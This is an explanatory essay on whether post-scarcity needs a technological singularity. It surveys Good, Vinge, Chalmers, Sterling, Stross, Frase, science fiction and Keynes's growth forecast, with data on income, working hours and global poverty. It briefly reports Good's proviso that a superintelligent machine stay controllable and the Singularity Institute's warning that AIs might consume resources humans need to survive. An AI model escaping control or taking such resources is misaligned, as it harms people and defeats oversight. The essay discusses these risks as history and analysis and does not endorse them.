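# Plenty without a singularity: the case for post-scarcity, gradual change and posthumanist futures

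## What do the words singularity, post-scarcity and posthuman mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds greater than human ones drive technology to change the world so fast that earlier expectations fail. Post-scarcity is a condition in which everyone easily has the necessities of life and much of what else they want, although some things stay scarce. Many long-run forecasts combine the two, predicting that machines will learn to improve themselves and bring about a singularity, and that plenty for all will follow. The opposing view holds that scarcity could largely end without a singularity, through ordinary economic growth, wider use of existing technology, or gradual automation. Writers in both camps use the word posthuman for whoever or whatever would live in the future they describe.

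All of these words have more than one meaning, and some disputes about the future arise because people use them in different senses.

### Good's argument and Vinge's definition

Most talk of a singularity rests on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people ever need to make, he wrote, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

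Good moved quickly from better machines to an intelligence explosion, and the philosopher David Chalmers filled in the step between them in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any human. It can design a more intelligent machine than the best human designers can, and since human designers made it, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Chalmers then arranged the argument as three premises. There will be human-level AI, later there will be AI more intelligent than any human, and later still there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, a looser timetable than most advocates use.

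This argument requires that intelligence be comparable across very different systems. Machines must also use the abilities they have, and Chalmers calls anything that stops them a "defeater", such as a nuclear war or a decision not to pursue the research. Even an endless series of better machines need not be an explosion, since the improvements could shrink. If one generation gained ten points on some scale of intelligence, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, halving each time, every machine would beat its predecessor but the total gain would never pass twenty points. So recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, leads to an explosion only if the gains stay large enough and the generations do not take too long.

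Good also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the error doesn't refute his argument, which only describes what would follow once such a machine existed.

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the idea in a short 1983 article and gave its best-known definition at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge called this event a singularity because it would be "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He described four ways it could happen. Computers might "wake up", large networks might become superhumanly intelligent together with their users, people might join themselves very closely to computers, or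 biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge's singularity is therefore broader than Good's explosion, in which machines do the designing.

Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that change would be fast. Animals solve new problems about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind able to run such experiments faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and that developments people had expected in a million years might come within a century. The analogy shows that such a jump has happened once, but it is weaker evidence that the next increase in intelligence would bring a jump of similar size.

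### Three senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity no longer has a finite value. For example, the fraction 1/(T − t) grows without limit as the time t approaches the date T. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot found in *Doomsday* (1960) that the human population had followed a curve of this kind for two thousand years. Each doubling had taken less time than the one before, and if that pattern continued, the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster did not believe this would happen, but wanted to draw attention to the problem of population growth. The curve was an excellent fit to the past data, but the web page *End of the world in 2026?* shows that the actual population diverged from it around the year 2000.

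Some arguments about computers use the same arithmetic. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Suppose that computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that human-level machines take over the design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics rule this out, but says the process might still go a long way before it reached a physical limit.

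*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that many people who expect a singularity argue only for exponential growth, and an exponential curve has no singular point. A quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years, but it is still finite on every later date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses "strong singularity" for machine intelligence that approaches infinity in finite time and "weak singularity" for machine intelligence that only exceeds human intelligence. The weak version is a much smaller claim, because machines could become more intelligent than humans while the world kept changing at its usual pace.

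"Singularity" can also mean a limit on what people can understand or foresee. Vinge's 1983 article, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes, compared the coming change to the space-time at the centre of a black hole. Later writers preferred the black hole's event horizon, the boundary beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), the comparison means that people can no more foresee events after superhuman minds arrive than they can see inside a black hole. Vinge expected this limit because a superior mind may differ from a human one in more than speed. He asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to one human insight.

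This is a claim about the limits of forecasting, and it could be true even if change beyond the horizon were slow. It also conflicts with the promise of plenty, because if nothing can be known about life after a singularity, nobody can say that people will be rich then. The image has lost this meaning in recent use. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that the world was past the event horizon, he meant a point of no return.

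In its loosest sense, "singularity" means very fast change, so the industrial revolution could already count as one. Vinge's essay cites a 1950s remark by the mathematician John von Neumann that ever faster technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge observed that von Neumann was apparently thinking of normal progress, without superhuman minds. Yudkowsky (2007) calls this school of thought "Accelerating Change". It holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. Its best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045.

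*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* describes the singularity as a combination of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The definition at the start of this section has the same three parts and leaves out infinity. Each part can occur without the others. If the economy absorbed superhuman minds over a century, for example, there would be no discontinuity, and technology can accelerate without any superhuman minds.

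### Three strengths of post-scarcity

"Post-scarcity" has a similar spread of meanings, from modest to impossible.

In its weakest sense, post-scarcity means that everyone's basic needs are met: food, shelter, medicine, schooling and some security. This is close to sufficiency, which means having enough for a decent life. Unlike wants, these needs are limited, since a person can eat only so much and live in only so many rooms. A world with moderate output could therefore meet them if it shared that output widely enough, and a much richer world could fail to meet them if it shared too little.

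A stronger version holds that most goods become nearly free, which depends mainly on the cost of making one more unit. Adrian Bowyer, who founded a project to build 3D printers that can print most of their own parts, has described how that cost might fall. Once a machine can copy itself, any owner can make more copies and sell them for less than the previous seller. Competition then pushes the price down to little more than the cost of materials and energy, and the same happens to whatever else the machine can make. The cost does not reach zero, because people still have to mine the metal and supply the power, and doing so causes ecological damage somewhere.

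The strongest version of post-scarcity would leave no want unmet. Almost no serious writer defends it, for reasons that have little to do with technology. Some goods are positional, meaning that their value depends on others having less of them. Only one runner can win a race, and a hilltop loses its empty view when everybody builds there. Other wants conflict, as when one neighbour wants silence and another wants to practise the drums. Nobody can spend the same evening in two places, and no factory can produce the love of a particular person. Damon Knight's grim novel *A for Anything* (1961) imagines a world where goods are free but wants remain. A device that duplicates any object makes material things worthless, human labour becomes the one thing of value, and the devices' owners turn to slavery to get it.

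Few people claim that post-scarcity would satisfy every human want, so showing that wants have no limit refutes hardly anyone. The current disputes are about two weaker versions, in which basic needs are met or goods become nearly free. Testing the first requires evidence about distribution as much as production, while testing the second requires evidence about how far costs can fall.

### Transhumanism, posthumanism and the posthuman

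Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed human limits such as disease, ageing and the capacity of the unaided brain. A posthuman is a being that might result from doing so for long enough. It would descend from humans or their technology but no longer be human in some important respect. Vinge used the word in this sense when he wrote of a "Post-Human era". His example of how far the change might go was a mind that lives for ever. He thought it would have to grow, because a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating loop of tape after a few thousand years, and that it might eventually have little fellow-feeling with the person it began as.

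Posthumanism is a family of philosophies that deny that the human being is separate from other living things and machines, or is the standard by which they should be judged. It does not require posthuman beings, since a posthumanist can hold this view about people as they are now, with no implants and no superintelligence. Posthumanists can also oppose transhumanists, who tend to keep the human individual at the centre and hope to make that individual stronger, whereas posthumanists question that central place.

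### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a singularity happens and whether people live in plenty are separate questions. A singularity could leave humans worse off. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that wanted an intelligence explosion to have good consequences, warned that human survival requires scarce resources and that AIs may have other uses for them. Vinge described plenty both with and without a singularity. In his most hopeful picture of a singularity, humans become their own successors and live in a golden age that keeps progressing. He also pictured a world in which nobody manages to automate the design of better hardware. Computers become very powerful and then stop improving, and no machine ever "wakes up". People would probably still see this as a golden age, but also as the end of progress.

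| | Plenty for people | Scarcity for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Singularity** | Vinge's best case: superhuman minds and a golden age that keeps progressing | The Singularity Institute's warning: AIs use up the resources that humans need to live |
| **No singularity** | Vinge's world of powerful computers that stop improving, a golden age without further progress | The world so far: advancing technology, and many people still without necessities |

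The lower left cell is the one in dispute, and Vinge gave it some support in passing. He argued that von Neumann's accelerating progress should not be called a singularity, because without superhuman minds "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He cited Gunther Stent's *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), which predicted an end to progress. Vinge meant the remark as a complaint, since he thought such riches were a poor substitute for transcendence. Still, Vinge, who did more than any other writer to spread the idea of the singularity, assumed that technical wealth does not depend on one. He gave no economic argument for this, and the riches could still belong to a few people.

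People who dislike the idea of a singularity often make three separate claims together. The first is that plenty does not need a singularity. One workable route to plenty by ordinary means would establish this, even if an intelligence explosion were certain to come first. The second is that a singularity is unlikely. This is a forecast about AI research and the economy, and it could be true even if the world stayed poor. The third is that a future without a singularity would be better. This is a value judgement, and it could be right even if a singularity were close, in which case it would be a reason to slow down or change course. Vinge doubted that anyone could do either. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an advantage in business or war that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

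## Which futures without a singularity have writers described?

In 1993 Vinge only sketched a world in which machines never wake up. He returned to it on 15 February 2007, in a talk for the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco group that encourages people to think in centuries and millennia. The occasion was awkward for him, because if a singularity makes the future unknowable, long-term thinking is pointless almost by definition. So in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) supposed that the singularity never arrives and asked what the next tens of thousands of years might be like.

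Other writers imagined similar worlds but asked different questions, such as whether comfortable people would still want progress and who would own the machines. They disagree about whether a world without a singularity would be rich.

### What a scenario can show

Vinge used the word "scenario" as planners do, and had already explained scenario planning to a computing conference (Vinge 2005). He told his audience not to trust any extrapolated trend, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection, but to work out several credible futures and watch for signs of each, so they could take advantage of a good one or perhaps prevent a bad one. He admitted that this approach does not cover every surprise.

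The novelist Karl Schroeder, in *I am the very model of a Singularitarian* (2011), describes foresight as designing against surprise. Planners commonly choose two uncertain questions, allow two answers to each, and describe the four worlds that result. Schroeder contrasts such sets of scenarios with the "default future", the one everybody assumes will happen.

A scenario can show that a future is coherent, meaning that its parts do not contradict each other. This matters when somebody claims that a singularity is inevitable. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find that strong claim in Vinge's early essays and separate it from the weaker view that a radical transformation is only likely. Only people who make the strong claim have to explain what rules out each coherent alternative, because the weaker view allows that the alternatives are possible but unlikely.

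Coherence is poor evidence of likelihood, though, because the details that make a story more believable also add conditions that make it less probable. Suppose that a future depends on four independent conditions, each with an 80 per cent chance of being met. The chance of all four being met is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, so the future is less likely than not even though each condition is likely to be met. The same reasoning applies to stories in which universal wealth follows a singularity.

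### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge suggests that a singularity might never happen because nobody ever learns how to "do the software". In 2005 he had expressed this idea as a mock counterpart to Moore's law, which observes that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Vinge's law held that the maximum possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware power would therefore add the same amount to what software can do, so ten doublings would make hardware about a thousand times more powerful but add only ten of these steps to software.

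The 2007 talk describes how such a limit might spread through the economy. Writing software remains a job for engineers, and projects meant to exploit faster machines fail more and more spectacularly, some so badly that their backers have to abandon them. Attempts at total automation also fail. Human flight controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could make a dozen collide at once. Customers who cannot use better chips stop asking for them, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though physics would have allowed more progress. Materials research then stagnates, partly because it relied on each new generation of computers. Data storage is among the last things to stop improving because its structure is simple and regular.

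In Vinge's scenario, people end up with superb entertainment and enormous databases that no program can properly exploit. By then, few are surprised that human-level AI has not arrived, or that nobody has built the tiny general-purpose assemblers once expected from nanotechnology. Vinge called the early years of this period the Age of Failed Dreams, and pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

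Vinge saw some comfort in a slowdown, because it might let people begin to catch up with what is already known. He cited "Edelson's law", which holds that the number of important insights nobody is making grows exponentially, because knowledge accumulates faster than human minds can use it. People would not have to be poor during a slowdown either. In 2005 Vinge had called the small computers embedded in ordinary products an economic miracle that makes most traditional goods "as cheap as dirt", and those computers would still exist after better ones stopped appearing.

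AI systems now write a good deal of working software, so a stall today would need a different cause from the one Vinge gave in his scenario. But his account of how a stall in one field could spread to others does not depend on the cause he gave.

### Nuclear war, a Golden Age or the Wheel of Time

Vinge drew humanity's long-term past and future as a set of curves without dates. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk, he plotted the power of the largest single energy source against the size of the human population, using logarithmic scales for both. The curve begins at 0.3 kilowatts and fewer than a hundred thousand people, passes through one-megawatt steam engines and a population of a billion, and reaches modern power plants of 13 gigawatts. The Black Death is barely visible at this scale. Vinge then extended the curve into the future in three ways.

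In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to annihilate the attacker. One "bad afternoon" of war returns humanity to the Stone Age, and the species gradually dwindles to extinction. Vinge was sceptical of some claims about nuclear winter and worried more about the logic of deterrence, under which very clever people work to ensure that ever greater destruction remains possible. He also thought that fear of nuclear terrorism had made people forget how narrowly the world survived the years from 1970 to 1990.

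"The Golden Age" is the hopeful path. The population falls peacefully and settles at around three billion, and everyone comes to enjoy a high standard of living. Vinge based his optimism on how fast people change, sometimes within a generation, when they have hope, information and communication. He also wanted research into extending life, since people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to plan that far ahead. Population and power later grow again, and after 20,000 or 50,000 years the species might become posthuman, something greater than human.

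In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly destroy civilisation and people rebuild it. Archaeologists and "software dumpster divers", who recover lost programs, become heroes. Vinge said that almost nothing is known about how severe such collapses would be or how long recovery would take, except that the worst could kill everyone. He thought self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth were the best protection, but that launch costs would first have to fall by at least a factor of ten.

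Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. He still regarded the singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future, which leaves open how likely a catastrophe is. He therefore believed that lasting plenty without a singularity was possible, but did not expect it. He worried more that people would destroy what they had than that they would fail to produce enough, which raises the separate question of whether any plateau would be stable.

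### Stent's golden age, in which plenty ends progress

Vinge compared his Golden Age to the one that Gunther Stent, a molecular geneticist at Berkeley, had described in *The Coming of the Golden Age*. Kirkus Reviews (1969) called Stent's book provocative but not conclusive. In Stent's account, progress ends because people succeed so well that they stop wanting it, whereas in Vinge's they still want it but cannot achieve it.

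Richard Dickerson and Max Delbrück explained the psychological mechanism in Stent's argument when they reviewed the book for the California Institute of Technology, where Stent had once worked under Delbrück. In his account, progress depends on what he called, following Nietzsche, the will to power, the desire to control the outside world for one's own purposes. People acquire this desire in childhood, and acquire more of it when life is insecure, because they need power over events to survive. Those who have it make life safer and richer, so their children grow up more secure and develop less of it, and their grandchildren less still, and progress therefore slows itself. Stent thought this decline had begun in the nineteenth century, with the wealth of the industrial revolution and the rise of liberal democracy, and he saw the beatniks and hippies around him as a sign of where it led.

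Stent added that the arts and sciences were running out of things to do. Artists had loosened the rules of style until none were left. Chemistry and biology would soon have no deep problems left, while physics was becoming too expensive and its aims too unclear. Mathematics was endless, but its future problems might be too hard for the human brain. If the world avoided war, a small minority who still had the old drive would keep the machinery running, and everyone else would live free from toil, with much of what Delbrück called "synthetic happiness". Stent compared this life to his idea of Polynesia. He meant the name "Golden Age" ironically and regretted what he foresaw.

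Delbrück thought the book bold and important, but noted that it assumed a lot, including that affluence would soon spread across the globe. Dickerson attacked Stent's mechanism with an example from prehistory. When people in the Middle East took up farming around 9000 BC, they too gained a surplus and some relief from the daily struggle for food. By Stent's reasoning, they should have lost the will to hunt and found nothing to replace it. Dickerson wrote that a few may have retired to their hammocks, but most did not, and the surplus eventually supported craftsmen, cities and writing. He thought natural selection had favoured curiosity, and that a curious species would find new uses for its freedom.

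This is strong evidence against the claim that security must kill ambition. Yet in Dickerson's history, farming technology changed little for ten thousand years after the first successes with crops and animals, and as late as 1700 most people lived in a way that an early farmer would have recognised. Progress can apparently slow for millennia without anybody losing the will to power. Stent wrongly expected progress to reach its upper limit within a few decades, but biology has kept producing discoveries ever since.

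### Two science fiction writers who rejected the singularity

Vinge observed in a 1993 essay that writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". Anyone who wanted to set a story in the next century had to include a singularity or explain its absence.

Bruce Sterling, a founder of cyberpunk fiction, gave his reasons for doubting the singularity in *The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole* (2004), an earlier talk in the Long Now series. He called it an end-of-history notion that was showing its age. Vinge had said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and Sterling pointed out that the world was still intelligible with 2005 only months away. This argument was weak because 2005 was the earliest date in Vinge's range. Sterling's better argument was that change is uneven. Computer networks had sped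 up wildly while water networks had not, and many places were short of water.

Sterling also complained that the argument never defines intelligence. An undefined quantity can be made to do anything on a graph, and he compared the result to dividing by zero. He suspected that the idea appealed to clever people because it implied that they would be gods if they became more like themselves. He also said that the Singularity lacked a business model, like a dot-com company of the 1990s. According to Stewart Brand's (2004) summary of the talk, Sterling then named the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses as earlier inventions that had seemed to break history in two. LSD had almost disappeared, and the bomb had become one of the world's many tools and problems. These examples show that people often mistake a shock for a break in history. They are weaker evidence about a machine that designs its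 own successors, because none of the three inventions could do that.

He quoted Vinge's complaint about a glut of unabsorbed technical riches and replied that it "sounds like a great description of the current historical epoch". In his view, the world without a singularity had already begun, and its difficulty was in using the technology it already had.

Sterling doubted that a singularity would come, but he also worried about what he called the industrialisation of human cognition. He discussed ways to slow a singularity down, from prizes for scientists who show restraint to a world government that hunts down dangerous research. If one came anyway, he expected it to be messy, with several singularities on different schedules and the people living through them finding most of life banal.

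Readers of Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, a novel about a singularity, kept assuming that he believed in one. He corrected them in *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), where he began by conceding that he could not prove a singularity impossible and was only estimating the odds.

Stross first argued that superhuman AI would have to come by way of human-equivalent AI, which nobody has much reason to build. Human intelligence grew out of a body and lasted because it helped primates survive. Much of what came with it, such as laziness, moods and wishes of one's own, is useless in a machine, and a buyer does not want a self-driving car that argues about the destination. Governments might also restrict such research, as they restrict work on human embryos, because switching off a conscious program might be murder. He thought people would prefer machines whose sense of self is fixed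 on the person they serve. Such a machine would treat its owner's needs as its own and would have no motive to improve itself.

This argument explains what people would buy better than it rules out an intelligence explosion. One commenter on the essay pointed out that it dealt only with AI modelled on humans. Another said he knew half a dozen people who would build a machine with a will of its own tomorrow if they could. Good's argument also requires only that machines design machines well, which a perfectly obedient machine could do if its owner asked for a better model.

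Stross's other two arguments concern mind uploading (copying a human mind onto a computer) and the hypothesis that people already live in a simulation. He wrote that uploading might be possible but would provoke a religious war, because it implies that there is no immortal soul. Uploaded minds would also keep longing for a natural environment, because human minds evolved with bodies in one. The simulation hypothesis cannot be tested from inside the simulation. Neither argument affects whether AI can improve itself. Stross concluded that it is unwise to live as if any of these things will arrive in one's lifetime. He expected instead that machines would grow ever more attentive to human needs, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

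### Frase's four futures

Peter Frase asked who would benefit from such technology, a question Stross had not raised in that essay. Frase's essay *Four Futures*, written during the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011 and published in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, starts from an economy so automated that it needs no human labour. What follows depends on whether energy and raw materials are abundant or scarce, and on whether people live as equals or under an elite.

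Frase calls a future with both abundance and equality communism. People still work, but only at things they find worthwhile, much as some now choose social work or organic farming over better-paid careers. Keynes similarly predicted that his grandchildren's generation would need to learn how to use its leisure. Frase did not expect perfect equality. People would still compete for esteem, but a musician's reputation would not bring political influence, whereas money today can buy most kinds of standing.

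If an elite keeps control in a world of abundance, Frase expects "rentism". Even if a machine could make anything, its owners could still charge for it through intellectual property law, which would require a licence for the machine and a fee for every pattern it copied. Everyone would then need an income to pay the fees, but the only jobs left would be in design, marketing, law and "guard labour", the work of protecting property from people who have none. Machines would gradually take over those jobs too, and the owners would run short of customers. Taxing the owners to give everyone an income would solve the problem, but each owner would prefer the others to pay. Rentism could last only while most people accepted scarcity created by law.

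In the other two futures, resources remain scarce. Under equality, Frase expects a kind of socialism that plans consumption more than production. Everyone receives an income as a right, which buys permits to use set amounts of energy and materials. People may trade their permits, and governments still have to settle disputes between regions and generations. Under hierarchy, scarcity leads to "exterminism". The rich no longer need workers but still fear them. They can buy off the poor or withdraw behind walls, but Frase thinks neither arrangement is stable, so the rich might kill the poor instead.

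Frase describes the four as ideal types and says that real societies would fall somewhere in between. They are useful because they show how the same machines could lead to four different worlds. They are weaker as futures without a singularity, because an economy that needs no human labour needs no human AI researchers either. Frase therefore assumes the condition from which Good derived an intelligence explosion, and he does not explain why the machines would make goods but not do AI research. If they only made goods, what stayed scarce and who owned the machines would be questions for economics as much as for politics.

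### Star Trek and Doctorow's novels

Frase's example of communism is *Star Trek*, where the replicator produces any object on demand and an obscure energy source runs it at almost no cost. Manu Saadia's book *Trekonomics* (2016) gives more weight to the institutions. In the Federation, the union of planets to which Earth belongs, replicators and what they make are public goods, and nobody needs a wage to use them. People work for discovery, reputation or the good of others. The Ferengi, a species of traders, also own replicators but charge for their use. Both societies have the same machine, so Saadia concludes that post-scarcity is less a matter of material wealth than a way a society can choose to organise itself.

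The comparison only partly supports that conclusion. It shows that replicators are not enough for shared plenty, but nobody in the series has to share plenty without them. The writers also gave the Federation nearly free energy, which removes most of the hard choices, and citizens who have largely lost interest in possessions.

Cory Doctorow makes less generous assumptions about people in his fiction. In his first novel, *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, material scarcity has ended and characters compete for "whuffie", a score of how much other people esteem them. Whuffie determines who runs shared projects, such as the attractions at Walt Disney World. Frase points out that popular people get more chances to do things that make them popular, so esteem can become concentrated among a few people, as capital does.

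In *Walkaway* (2017), a few immensely rich families dominate ordinary society, and people with no prospects there leave for abandoned land. They build what they need with fabricators, salvaged materials and designs that anyone may copy, and nobody owns the results. When newcomers take over an inn and want to rank its residents by their contributions, the woman who did most to build it leaves and helps to build another. However, some characters also learn to run copies of human minds on computers, a technology that people associate with a singularity.

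The Federation keeps its abundance public through a government that its citizens trust. The walkaways have no such government and rely on being able to leave, which works only while rebuilding is easy and they have somewhere to go. A real community that tried this would still need computer chips from large, distant factories. In 2005 Vinge called semiconductors modern civilisation's single point of failure and suggested encouraging hobbyists who work without them.

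## Could ordinary economic growth end scarcity?

In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that compound growth would largely end scarcity within a century. Under compound growth, output rises by a similar percentage every year, so each year's gain is larger than the last. Unlike most of the futures in the previous section, his prediction didn't assume a new machine, such as the replicator, or a new kind of society.

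We can soon check his forecast, but it covered only the rich countries. Extending it to everyone also raises the questions of whether growth reaches the poorest people and whether the planet can supply the energy.

### Keynes's forecast for 2030

Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) as the Great Depression was setting in, and advised his readers to look past it. He argued that the average person's standard of living had hardly changed from about 2000 BC until 1700, with the best periods at most twice as good as the worst. It had then risen about fourfold in Europe and the United States, although the population had grown enormously. He attributed this rise to new technology and the accumulation of capital, and saw no reason why either should stop.

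To illustrate compound interest, Keynes traced Britain's foreign investments back to the treasure that Francis Drake took from Spain in 1580. Queen Elizabeth invested about £40,000 of her share. Keynes reckoned that, at 3¼ per cent a year, this sum would have grown by 1930 to the £4 billion that Britain then held abroad.

Keynes predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times higher in a hundred years. An income that grows at a rate g for a century becomes (1 + g)¹⁰⁰ times as large, so growth of 2 per cent a year multiplies it by about 7.2. (Keynes did a similar sum for capital and got seven and a half.) A fourfold rise needs growth of only 1.4 per cent a year, and an eightfold rise needs 2.1 per cent. Small differences in the rate matter a great deal over a century, since 1 per cent a year would multiply income by 2.7 and 3 per cent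 would multiply it by 19.

Whether people eight times richer would have enough depends on which needs are counted. Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which are for things that lift them above their neighbours. He accepted that relative needs might have no limit, because the standard rises as everyone gets richer. The things that meet them, known as positional goods, will stay scarce in any economy. But he thought absolute needs could soon be met, in the sense that people would prefer to spend their remaining energy on something other than making money. That would solve, or nearly solve, the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence.

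Keynes expected people to find leisure difficult, because evolution and habit had trained them to strive. Most would still want some work, so they would share what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. His forecast assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. He wrote that the change would "all happen gradually, not as a catastrophe", as larger and larger groups of people became free of economic necessity.

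### Income and working hours since 1930

Income rose about as much as Keynes expected, even though a world war began within ten years of his essay and the world's population has roughly quadrupled since. In Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), a collection of sixteen economists' responses to his essay, Fabrizio Zilibotti calculated that income per person had grown by 2.9 per cent a year over half a century. That is a fourfold rise in fifty years. Over a hundred years, the same rate would produce a 17-fold rise, more than double Keynes's highest figure.

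Zilibotti's average is a generous test of Keynes's forecast, which was for countries that were already rich. The average covers the whole world and weights countries by population, so the rapid growth of China and India counts heavily. In a later paper, *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, Curtis and Lugauer (2025) give a lower estimate, with world output per person growing 1.9 per cent a year between 1970 and 2022. A century at that pace would multiply income by about 6.6, which is well inside Keynes's range.

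Working hours have fallen much less than Keynes expected when he forecast a 15-hour week. Government Executive's *Why Americans Work So Much Despite Economist John Maynard Keynes' Prediction* (2016) reports that the average American working week fell from 47 hours in 1930 to just under 39 in 1970, then stopped falling. For Britain, the American think tank AIER gives about 45 hours around 1930 and 32 more recently, a fall of 13 hours when Keynes's forecast required 30. *Why Do We Work More than Keynes Expected*, by the labour economist Richard Freeman, gives 2005 averages of 34.7 hours in the United States and 27.6 in Germany, which had one of the shortest weeks. These sources may count hours differently, but none of their figures is close to 15.

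The average working week also leaves out two opposing changes. Many more women now have paid jobs, and Freeman found that paid hours per American adult rose by about 10 per cent between 1970 and 2005, while hours of housework fell. But Zilibotti pointed out that people spend a much smaller share of their lives working than they did in 1930, so some of the leisure Keynes expected has come outside the working week.

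### Why people kept working

Higher wages affect working hours in two ways. People can afford more time off, which economists call the income effect. But each hour off also costs them more in lost pay, which encourages them to work. Economists call this the substitution effect. Freeman explains that Keynes, like most economists until late in the twentieth century, expected the income effect to be stronger. In practice the two have been closer in strength, and for many married women, higher wages encouraged work more than their husbands' higher incomes discouraged it.

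Gary Becker and Luis Rayo suggested in Pecchi and Piga's collection that Keynes had wrongly generalized from the English gentlemen around him, who lived on land and investments and so lost no wages by being idle. Most well-off people today earn their money by working, so they lose income when they work less. Becker and Rayo compared the gentlemen with citizens of some Gulf states, who live largely on oil revenue and reportedly work three or four hours a day, close to what Keynes predicted for everyone.

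Inequality gives people another reason to work long hours. Extra hours may lead to a promotion, which is worth more where pay varies widely. Freeman reports that Americans work longer than people in more equal rich countries, and that within the United States people work longer in occupations with more unequal pay. Income per head was 30 to 40 per cent higher in the United States than in France and Germany when he wrote, but employed Americans worked 30 per cent more hours, and a larger share of adults had jobs. Output per hour was therefore about the same. The Europeans had taken part of their wealth as free time, with the help of unions and labour laws that limited hours.

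Some people like their jobs. Freeman thought many would choose to work more than fifteen hours a week under almost any conditions, because they meet other people at work, and he noted that losing a job makes people unhappier than losing income does. Edmund Phelps argued in the same collection that people need new problems to solve, and that a rich economy can give more people jobs that provide them. These motives count against Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week, but they are hardly evidence of scarcity.

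Other contributors doubted that absolute needs stay the same as people get richer. Robert Frank and Benjamin Friedman pointed to products that did not exist or were rare in 1930, such as air conditioners and home computers, which created new wants. Jean-Paul Fitoussi argued that people must meet certain needs to take part in society, so those needs change as society does. Medical care is probably the clearest case, since patients now want treatments that did not exist in 1930, and they do not want them for status.

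Most people in rich countries could have something like Keynes's fifteen-hour week if they accepted an older standard of living. If an American worker earning five times the 1930 income cut the week from 34.7 hours to fifteen at the same hourly pay, he or she would still earn more than twice the 1930 income. But the worker might struggle to pay today's rent or medical bills, and Freeman stresses that low-paid workers have trouble finding enough work to live decently. Keynes paid almost no attention to how countries would share out their growing income, and the economist Robert Solow called this "a serious flaw" in Pecchi and Piga's collection. Long hours may therefore be a choice for a well-paid professional, but they show that scarcity has not ended for a cleaner with two jobs.

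### How much growth would the whole world need?

In *How much economic growth is necessary to reduce global poverty substantially* (Our World in Data, 2021), the economist Max Roser asked what it would take to make the whole world about as free of poverty as Denmark. He counted people as poor if they lived on less than $30 a day, adjusted for price differences, which is roughly the poverty line in rich countries. By this standard, 85 per cent of the world's people were poor, compared with 14 per cent of Danes.

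Sharing the existing income equally would not be enough, because the world average was only about $16 a day. Roser calculated that even if every person received exactly $30 a day, the world economy would have to become 2.7 times as large by the end of the century, partly because he expected the population to grow by 44 per cent.

He supposed that every country reaches Denmark's average income of about $55 a day and becomes as equal as Denmark. He multiplied $55 by the projected population in 2100 and divided the result by the world's total income in 2017. The answer was 5.1, so the world economy would have to grow about fivefold to reach the Danish level.

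An economy growing by 2 per cent a year would take about 81 years to grow fivefold (ln 5 ÷ ln 1.02), or 82 years using the exact figure of 5.1. Some of that growth would only keep up with the population. Average income per person would have to rise about three and a half times, which takes 64 years if it grows by 2 per cent a year.

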